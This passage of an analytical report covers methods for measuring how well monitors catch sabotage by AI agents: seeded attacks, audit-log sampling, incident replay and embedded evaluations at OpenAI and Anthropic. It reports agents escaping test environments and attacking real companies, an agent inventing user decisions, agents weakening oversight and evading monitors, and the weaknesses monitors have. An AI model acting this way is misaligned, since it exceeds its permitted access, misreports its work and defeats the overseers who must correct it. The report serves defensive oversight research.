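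Keeping seeds rare makes the test slow. Anthropic's researchers reviewed 50 trajectories a week in April. At that rate, 65 seeds spread over six months would make up 5 percent of what they read, and keeping the share to 1 percent would take two and a half years. Most evaluators will have to accept a higher share and treat the result as probably a little optimistic, or use fewer seeds and accept a wider interval.

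Planting cases also affects how reviewers perform. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and added trials with a known target, followed by feedback. In one experiment, this raised detection of the other rare targets from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. In another, where students looked for two letters and every planted trial contained the same one, detection of the unplanted letter did not improve. The results suggest that planted targets help mainly because people come to expect that type of target more often.

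A long seeded test could therefore teach reviewers to find the kinds of sabotage the evaluator plants without making them better at finding other kinds. The catch rate would then rise more than the protection. Varying the seeds and withholding feedback until the end of the test should reduce this problem, but reviewers will still learn something if they escalate a seed and the response to it suddenly stops.

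A developer might want this training effect for its own sake. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and Caplin (2026, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*) found that including more positives among the feedback cases reduced misses, even though positives stayed at 20 percent of the unlabelled images. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets with feedback have also increased false alarms. It would be sensible to run training and measurement as separate programmes, with different cases.

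### What airport tests suggest about seeded scores

Airports have planted threats long enough to show whether scores on planted cases predict performance on real objects. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images, which the system added to 2.9 percent of the bags seen by 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

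Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threat images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79 percent of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90 percent on projected images to find 90 percent of actual threats.

Some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34 percent contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This probably had little effect on the scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects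 in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners and found that threats at odd angles to the rest of the luggage were easier to find. They calculated that without that artefact, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent.

Inserting a finished trajectory into a monitor's records is like projecting a threat into an X-ray image, while having an agent misbehave in the real environment is closer to a covert test. An evaluator could use many insertions to track changes in the detection rate over time, and fewer live runs to check its absolute level. If reviewers catch 90 percent of insertions but only 75 percent of comparable live runs, the lower figure is the better guide to real attacks.

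The airport and laboratory effects probably won't be the same size in AI monitoring. None of these studies tested people reading agent trajectories. A screener searches an image in seconds, whereas a reviewer may spend several minutes on a trajectory and has a flag pointing to the suspicious step, which could make the target harder to overlook. But the reviewer still has to decide whether that step has an innocent explanation, and hundreds of false alarms could make one seem more likely. Reviewers may therefore become more reluctant to escalate, though we don't know by how much. The AI stages shouldn't have this problem as long as the monitor scores each trajectory without access to earlier ones.

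### When the developer refuses live seeding

A developer may reasonably refuse to allow fake attacks in its working systems. The evaluator can then test the monitor through an interface or a sandbox, but needs evidence that the monitor being tested is the one in use.

The simplest evidence is a version record, which should list the model, prompt, threshold, routing rules and filters, with the date of every change. Hashes of the prompt and settings would let the evaluator confirm, without reading the files, that they stayed the same throughout the test. However, matching hashes don't prove that the live system used those files.

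Replaying past cases gives more direct evidence. The evaluator chooses flagged and unflagged trajectories from the production logs and runs them through the test monitor. If the monitor is deterministic, any difference from the recorded verdict needs an explanation. Suppose a developer secretly sends 10 percent of live traffic to a cheaper monitor that gives a different verdict on one case in five. Only 2 percent of replayed verdicts would then differ from the recorded ones. A replay of 100 cases would have a 13 percent chance of finding no differences, compared with 0.2 percent for 300 cases.

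Most monitors built on language models vary from run to run, so some differences are normal. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks whether commercial APIs serve the model that customers pay for, offers a way to handle this. It compares each reply from an API with many replies from a local copy of the stated model, ranking them all by a numerical score. If the models are the same, the API's reply should be equally likely to land in any position.

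An evaluator can adapt this idea to a monitor that returns numerical scores, using the test monitor in place of the local copy. For example, the evaluator runs each of 200 past cases through the test monitor 19 times and ranks the recorded production score among the new ones, breaking ties at random. If the two monitors match, the production score should be the lowest of the 20 in about 10 cases. If it is the lowest in 40 cases, the production monitor probably gives lower scores than the test monitor, and its catch rate may be lower too.

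Tests of the model itself have other limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways a provider could hide that it had swapped in a different model, such as recognising test questions or mixing replies from two models. Statistical comparisons of the output text withstood some of these tactics but not others. Where the provider released log-probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each word was, tests that used them gave stronger guarantees. Many monitors return only a score or a flag, which contains far less information than a page of text.

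*API-TAIL* (2026) also accounts for honest providers, who may change the sampling temperature or add a default prompt without telling anyone. Its test aims to detect partial substitution from the text alone, without mistaking these changes for a different model. The test requires the stated model's weights, so an outside evaluator could use it for a monitor built on an open-weight model but not for one built on Claude or GPT. For a closed model, a member of the developer's staff could run it under the evaluator's supervision.

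A test that ignores changes in prompts and settings would miss some changes that matter a great deal for monitoring. For example, a developer could raise the threshold and the model would still pass every identity test. Evaluators therefore need the replay and the version record even when they can verify the model. None of these checks measures what the filters and reviewers do with a flag, so an evaluator who hasn't seeded sabotage into the pipeline should report the result as recall at the monitor.

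## Sampling the audit logs

A seeded test shows how the pipeline handles invented attacks, but not whether an agent has already done something harmful that nobody noticed. To find that out, the evaluator has to read records of real work, including trajectories that the monitor passed as harmless and trajectories that no monitor read. If an agent removed an access check and the monitor let the edit through, those records may contain the only evidence.

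### Choosing which trajectories to read

In a simple random sample, every trajectory on the list has the same chance of selection, so the share of harmful trajectories in the sample estimates the share in the whole list.

Random sampling works well for misbehaviour that is fairly common. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and some from work at Transluce, a research organisation. A language model judged whether the agent had weakened a monitoring or review process without permission. The model found severe cases in 1.9 percent of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 57 of them. The rate was 0.0 percent in Transluce's 3,671 sessions, which means one case at most. Because the two rates differ so much, an evaluator can't use public sessions to estimate how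 often agents misbehave inside an AI company.

Harmful acts matter more in some kinds of work than in others. Stratified sampling divides the list into groups and draws a separate random sample from each, so the evaluator can read more of the risky work. Suppose an evaluator can read 3,000 of one million trajectories, and 50,000 of the million involve credentials, access controls or the administration of computing clusters. If none of the 3,000 turns out to be harmful, the 95 percent upper limits on what remains depend on how the evaluator divided the reading:

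| | Read from risky work | Read from the rest | Harmful trajectories possible in risky work | Harmful trajectories possible overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 150 | 2,850 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Extra weight on risky work | 2,000 | 1,000 | 75 | 2,840 |

The extra weight gives a much tighter limit for the entries where an attack would do the most damage, but a looser one for the whole list.

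If the evaluator finds harmful trajectories, it has to scale up each group's result separately. Four finds among the 2,000 risky trajectories suggest 100 harmful ones in that group, and one find among the other 1,000 suggests 950 in the rest, for a total of 1,050. Pooling the five finds would give 1,667, which is wrong because the evaluator read risky trajectories at a much higher rate. The estimate of 1,050 is still very uncertain, since 90 percent of it comes from one trajectory.

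The developer can also misjudge which work is risky. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic that its monitor sampled at 0.2 percent. Every group therefore needs a reasonable sample, including the flags that later filters or reviewers dismissed. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

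### A clean sample of unflagged trajectories

An evaluator can check a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor did not flag to estimate how many it should have flagged. Lawyers use the same method in large lawsuits, where software often sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant. They check a random sample of the documents the software rejected, called an elusion sample, to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

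Suppose there are one million unflagged trajectories, and the evaluator reads a random 3,000 and finds nothing harmful. By the usual bound for a test with no misses, up to 0.1 percent of the million, or about 1,000 trajectories, could still be harmful. If the monitor caught 50 harmful trajectories over the same period, its recall could be as low as

50 / (50 + 1,000) = 4.8 percent

Recall could also be 100 percent, because there may be nothing left to find. Reading 3,000 trajectories takes about 250 hours at five minutes each, and afterward the evaluator knows only that recall is between about 5 and 100 percent.

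Supporting a stronger claim takes far more reading, even if every trajectory turns out to be harmless:

| Recall of at least | Harmful trajectories that may remain | Trajectories to read | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 20% | 200 | 14,800 | 1,230 |
| 50% | 50 | 57,000 | 4,750 |
| 80% | 12 | 206,000 | 17,200 |
| 90% | 5 | 393,000 | 32,800 |

Five minutes is optimistic for long tasks. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and one model took more than 1,800 actions before it discovered the company it later attacked. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. At that rate, 3,000 would take more than a year.

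The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every harmful trajectory they see. If they overlook 30 percent, up to 1,430 harmful trajectories could remain, and recall could be as low as 3.4 percent.

Finding one harmful trajectory in the 3,000 would hardly narrow the range. The best estimate would be 333 in the million, with an interval from about 8 to 1,860, and recall could be from 3 to 86 percent. The trajectory would probably be more useful than the estimate, because the developer could investigate a real failure.

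When real sabotage is rare, seeding makes recall much easier to measure, because the evaluator supplies the harmful cases instead of hunting for them. If the monitor catches all 59 of 59 seeded attacks, that supports a recall of at least 95 percent for attacks of that kind. An elusion sample is better for putting an upper bound on undetected harm, because nobody has to guess in advance what the harm would look like. It can show that no more than about one unflagged trajectory in a thousand is harmful.

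### Letting a model read first

A model can read far more trajectories than people can, so the evaluator could have a model scan the whole list, then have people read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. But the scanning model is itself a monitor with an unknown miss rate, and if it is the same model that the developer's monitor runs on, the two may well miss the same things.

To avoid false alarms, Transluce's researchers tested their instructions for the judge, Claude Opus 5, on 100 randomly chosen sessions and rewrote the instructions after checking the cases it called severe. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued the opposite side of every severe case before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. These checks make the reported cases more credible, but the second model did not review the sessions that Opus 5 had passed or rated as minor, so the true rates could be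 higher.

Models also have trouble connecting events that are far apart. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that language models judged sequences of events much less accurately as the events got further apart and as the number of rules to check increased. They propose that a model only label individual events, while a conventional program checks whether the sequence breaks a formal rule. With this method, even small models matched or outperformed the most capable models judging alone. In the bug fix example, the rule could be that an agent that removes an access check must not read the protected data until somebody restores the check. The program would apply this rule equally well whether the agent read the data two steps later or two thousand. But the method needs a rule for each kind of harm, so it can't find harm that nobody has thought to describe.

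People can misread trajectories too. In July 2026, Anthropic described its first three cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, partly because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. The evaluator should therefore write down what counts as harmful before reading anything, and have a second person read the doubtful cases independently.

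### Records missing from the list

The transcripts that led to that reassessment also show how a sampling frame can fail. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began looking for break-ins in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

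The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic wanted to disclose the first three incidents quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January 2026 run behind the fourth incident.

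In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the original search had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. An evaluator should ask the same questions about any list of records before sampling from it.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents but no others of similar or worse severity.

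A wider list is less likely to omit an incident, but a random sample from it is much less likely to include one. The first three incidents involved six runs. If each run produced one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 from the original 141,000 would have had a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the six. All four incidents involved seven runs, and a random sample of 3,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including at least one of the seven. With a list that long, the only practical option is to search for particular signs, so the result depends on how well the search works.

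The wider search found all four known incidents, which is weak evidence that it works well. Four independent incidents would support only the claim that recall is at least 47 percent, and these were not independent, because the same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search. Drawing an elusion sample from the 472 million transcripts that the first stage passed over would help only a little. Even if all 3,000 sampled transcripts were harmless, about 470,000 of the 472 million could still be harmful.

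A log can also contain every transcript but be missing flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that, from May 2025 to April 2026, kept Anthropic's filters against biological misuse from blocking anything on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags.

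These filters look for people misusing a model, not for agents committing sabotage, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way. An evaluator who worked from the monitor's flags would find none for the affected traffic and might conclude that nothing suspicious had happened there. The evaluator should instead sample from the raw transcripts and check that each source of traffic produces a plausible number of flags. If a platform handles millions of exchanges without a false alarm, its monitor is probably not running or not recording.

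Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could search them later. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result for the 62 depends only on the readers' judgement, since they read every transcript. Finding none in the sample of 30 is still consistent with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems elsewhere that it didn't know about.

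### Replaying known incidents

Once someone finds a harmful trajectory in the logs, an evaluator can run it through any monitor that accepts its format. Anthropic did this with the first three of its four incidents, using several safeguards that had not been running at the time. The table shows what each safeguard would have done.

| | Claude Mythos 5 incident | Internal research model incident | Claude Opus 4.7 incident |
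|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Probably missed | Flagged | Flagged |

The cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, have the best record here, but they also block legitimate security tests. They flagged the opening instructions of all three exercises, before the agents had done anything. Anthropic leaves them off during cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much, so their perfect score is weak evidence that they can separate harmful runs from ordinary ones.

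Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning misled the offline monitor, which flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. Its April version flagged roughly the same share of ordinary internal traffic, so reviewers would have had little reason to single out this run. The monitor caught the research model, but probably only because that model's output identified the harm. Catching two out of three gives an interval for recall of 9 to 99 percent, which is too wide to be informative. The reasons for the miss and the lucky catch are more useful, because an evaluator can write new attacks to test whether the same weaknesses appear elsewhere.

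Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built them afterwards to detect this sort of behaviour, so an evaluator should test them on incidents that weren't used to design them. Replay also can't show how an agent would react to a block. In a few experiments where Anthropic let the models continue after auto mode blocked them, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

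A replay set should leave out cases that the monitor being tested originally found. If the monitor found 50 harmful trajectories in live use, it will probably flag most of them again, and including them would push its measured recall towards 100 percent.

### Making sure the records are genuine

Even a well-designed sample is unreliable if the developer can influence which records it contains. A dishonest developer could leave out the worst trajectories, and an honest one might pick short, tidy ones because they are easier to explain. The evaluator should therefore select the sample, and only after the developer has fixed the set of records.

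The developer fixes the set by listing every trajectory from the agreed period, with an identifier and a hash of its contents, and giving the evaluator a hash of the whole list. The random numbers come afterwards, for example from a public lottery draw on a date both sides agreed beforehand, so neither side can steer the selection. The evaluator then requests the chosen trajectories and checks each one against its hash. The check fails if the developer removed or edited a trajectory after submitting the list.

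The evaluator should not replace missing records with new draws. If the developer can't produce 30 of the 3,000 sampled trajectories, that suggests about 10,000 are missing from the full million, ten times the 1,000 harmful ones that a clean sample would have left possible. The records may be missing for a harmless reason, such as a disk failure, but the evaluator still has to report them as missing.

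Fixing the list at the start of an audit doesn't protect records from changes made before then. A tamper-evident log can do that if the developer has kept one all along. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, perhaps once a day. Any later change to the entries that hash covers would then produce a mismatch. The method can't reveal an event that the system never recorded, such as the missing flags on the contractor platforms, or an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

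The evaluator needs records from a separate system to find missing or false entries. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) considers a central registry for AI agents that may drop, alter or invent entries. One of the paper's defences checks network, host and database logs for signs of this, and in tests the registry kept about 95 percent of its normal speed on the most common requests. An attacker who controlled all of those logs could still make them agree, so the comparison is most useful when different people or companies run the systems.

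At an AI developer, suitable records might include the history of the code repository, the job list of a computing cluster and the cloud provider's bills. The evaluator should check the logs against these records in both directions. For example, they could pick 500 changes that agents made to the repository and look for the trajectory behind each one. If 15 have no trajectory, about 3 percent of agents' code changes are missing from the logs. They could also pick 500 trajectories in which an agent reports changing code and confirm that each change appears in the repository, which would expose trajectories that describe work that never happened.

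Agents have falsified records. For example, Transluce found a coding agent that had invented a dozen decisions by its user and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The developer should therefore keep the logs on a system that agents can't write to directly. In October 2026, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

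### Privacy limits on outside readers

Audit logs can contain customers' data, employees' conversations and trade secrets, so a developer may have legal and commercial reasons to keep outsiders from reading them. The simplest solution is to exclude sensitive sessions, but then the sample doesn't cover them, and they may be the ones where an agent could do the most harm. The evaluator should at least get a count of the trajectories that each exclusion removes, because an upper limit of 1,000 harmful trajectories in a million doesn't apply to another 200,000 that were excluded.

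Redaction keeps those sessions in the sample but can remove the evidence. In the bug fix example, a reader who can't see what the access check protected would struggle to tell sabotage from tidying up. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outside investigators need complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct an incident.

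Outside research on how people use AI has some precedent. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Studies of typical use can often work with totals, but sabotage may consist of a single line in a single trajectory.

As a compromise, the evaluator could read complete trajectories on the developer's premises without taking copies. If that isn't possible, the evaluator could write the instructions for a model that reads the logs inside the developer's systems and reports only counts. The evaluator would then need to add known harmful trajectories to the logs to measure how many the model misses.

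The developer could also have its own staff read the sample while the evaluator checks part of their work. This saves effort only if the evaluator trusts the staff. Suppose employees read 3,000 trajectories and report nothing harmful, and the evaluator rereads a random 300 and agrees. Without relying on the employees' judgement, the evaluator has a clean sample of only 300. The million trajectories could then still contain about 10,000 harmful ones, compared with about 1,000 for a clean sample of 3,000.

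## What access inside the company adds

The checks described so far all rely on something the developer has told the evaluator. The monitor behind the test interface may not be the one in use, the list of trajectories may be incomplete, and the figure for monitored traffic may be out of date. An evaluator working inside the company can check the developer's claims against the code, the records and the accounts of the people who run the system.

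### Routing, prompts, unmonitored traffic and reviewers

When an evaluator submits attacks through an interface, every attack reaches the monitor, so the test can't show which runs would normally be routed there. Someone inside the company can trace a particular run through the routing rules. In the bug fix example, they could find out whether a run that this engineer started with her usual tools and settings would have reached a monitor.

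The monitor's prompt can help explain a miss. Suppose the prompt lists stolen data and deleted files but doesn't mention weakened security settings. If the monitor misses the removed access check, that miss is probably part of a pattern, and the evaluator can test this by writing more attacks of that type. An outsider who sees only verdicts might need dozens of cases to notice the pattern.

An evaluator who knows the monitor's prompt can also write attacks that are harder to catch, which changes what the test measures. Whether that is fair depends on what the developer's agents can read. If the prompt is in a code repository where agents work every day, a misaligned agent could know it too. An insider can check whether agents have that access instead of guessing, as an outsider must.

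An API user sees only their own traffic. An evaluator who is given logs sees more, but has to ask for the job lists and bills that would reveal runs missing from those logs. An insider with enough access can search those lists and bills directly and follow up on anything odd the same day.

Human review is hard to study from outside the company. A seeded test shows how often reviewers dismiss an attack, but an evaluator inside the company can also ask reviewers why they dismissed it, read their instructions and see how long the queue is. Reviewers probably read more carefully when an evaluator is watching, so observing them can't replace a seeded test.

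Employees also know things that nobody has written down. Suppose three of a company's 200 engineers know that one service bypasses the monitor. An evaluator who interviews ten engineers at random has only a 14 percent chance of reaching any of the three. The evaluator will probably learn about the gap only if one of the three comes forward, so the rules on who may approach an evaluator matter more than the number of interviews.

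Inside access doesn't make a small sample any larger, so a catch rate from 100 attacks is just as uncertain wherever the evaluator sits.

### The summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI to stress-test its internal monitoring. According to the broadcaster CNA, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

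They found several new vulnerabilities, including ways agents could have kept some of their activity from being monitored. A METR employee had also found several during a three-week exercise at Anthropic, which covered part of the monitoring and security systems and which METR published in March.

The pilot's most useful result for checking a catch rate is an estimate of coverage, the share of traffic the monitor could have read. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the evaluators put this at only about 75 to 94 percent for internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. If the monitor read everything it could, caught 90 percent of the attacks in it, and attacks were spread evenly across all the agents' traffic, it would catch between 68 and 85 percent of attacks overall. Evaluators could not have learned the coverage by sending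 test attacks through an interface, however many they sent. Even with inside access, their estimate spans 19 percentage points.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

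OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. To verify it, an evaluator would have to repeat the original attempts and try new variations, because a patch might stop only the exact version in the report. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so the coverage estimate may be too low for the current system. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a newer estimate.

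In a separate investigation, outside researchers had much less time. During a cybersecurity exercise in July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days and eventually six. They had so much material to read that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

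*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists further limits on that investigation. The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Being on site is of limited use without time to read the records. An evaluator with six days has to sample them or let a model read them first, which brings back the problems of checking logs from outside.

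### Reviews of what companies submit

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. By November 2026 it had published five reviews, starting with one of a pilot report in October 2025. The two most recent, dated 20 October and 5 November, cover the August 2026 report's sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on risks from automated research.

For example, when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy and other materials. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

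METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It recommended a deeper investigation of disguised misaligned reasoning. Anthropic's output-only monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that writes down an innocent version of its reasoning.

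A review like this can confirm that a developer has described its evidence fairly and that the conclusions follow from it. METR found the evidence generally clear. But a reviewer who reads that a monitor flagged 170 of 187 attacks can only judge whether 187 was enough and whether the attacks were hard to detect, because someone has to run the monitor to find out whether it would flag them again.

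METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. This pilot assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside each company between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out the evidence it planned to use in such assessments: real-world impacts, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies. The Frontier Risk Report states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The summer pilot's terms allowed less disclosure about redactions.

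A developer's answers to an evaluator's questions can be useful even when the evaluator can't verify them. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities and its monitoring results were not misleading. An evaluator who tests a monitor through an interface could ask similar questions, such as whether the developer changed the threshold for the test. The developer could still answer falsely, but a false written answer would be harder to excuse later than leaving a vague impression.

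### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and that month it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

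The table combines the terms the parties announced. Goodfire, in the last row, is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to |
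| METR, first assessment | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Covers one run |
| METR, second assessment | The monitors, more broadly than in the summer pilot | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected evaluations | No published results on internal-only models |
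| Goodfire | Training runs, using the models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The unfinished agreement would therefore check the monitors most directly. Two of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also concern monitoring: whether models have tried to subvert their oversight during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. METR's first assessment could also reveal what monitors miss, since METR sets its own priorities within the run. But any misses it finds will be from training, and a monitor may perform differently on the agents employees use every day.

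The access falls well short of an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult code, training data and records only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable.

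Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). According to the same article, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knows about a gap in the monitoring may well stay silent under that rule.

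OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce can request more access as it goes, and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### How much access a check needs

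Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access in a controlled experiment. They trained small neural networks to audit other models, and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A catch rate is also an average of a model's outputs, so an evaluator who can choose between 300 more attack trajectories and access to the internals of the monitor's model should usually take the trajectories.

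The second task gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot these false answers. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how reliably they ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries they made. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when auditors could also see the number behind each prediction, and reached roughly 0.7 when they could see all the model's internals.

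An evaluator who receives only flags could be in a similar position if the developer secretly used a different monitor to produce them. Asking for scores as well as flags would help and takes fairly little extra effort. Comparing replayed cases with production records gives the evaluator evidence that these auditors didn't have. The audited models were tiny classifiers with five input features, so the exact numbers won't carry over to monitors built on language models.

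In the third task, auditors had to detect lies by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals scored 0.90. One with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92, and one with the full set of transcripts and a single layer scored 0.98. This suggests that access to internals might help detect a monitor that lets sabotage through on purpose. But auditors with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, and nobody has examples of real collusion to train on.

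These experiments support the view that evaluators can measure a catch rate without the weights. They can't show how much working inside the company helps, because none of them varied access to routing rules, audit logs or staff, which are the main things an embedded evaluator gains.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the company's processes as well as its models. The first level is the best current practice. The paper recommends the second, which gives auditors more non-public information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers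 the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

A catch rate measured through an interface belongs near the bottom of this scale, because the evaluator accepts the developer's word that the monitor is the real one. The summer pilot went deeper, but it covered only a small part of the company, with two people examining one system for three weeks. The paper also recommends that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a coverage estimate could expire when the routing rules change. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit if companies commissioned more audits.

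In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research goes much further and argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It says testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer uses the model internally, the model may recognise tests, and safety depends heavily on the procedures around the model, including whether monitors cover all deployments.

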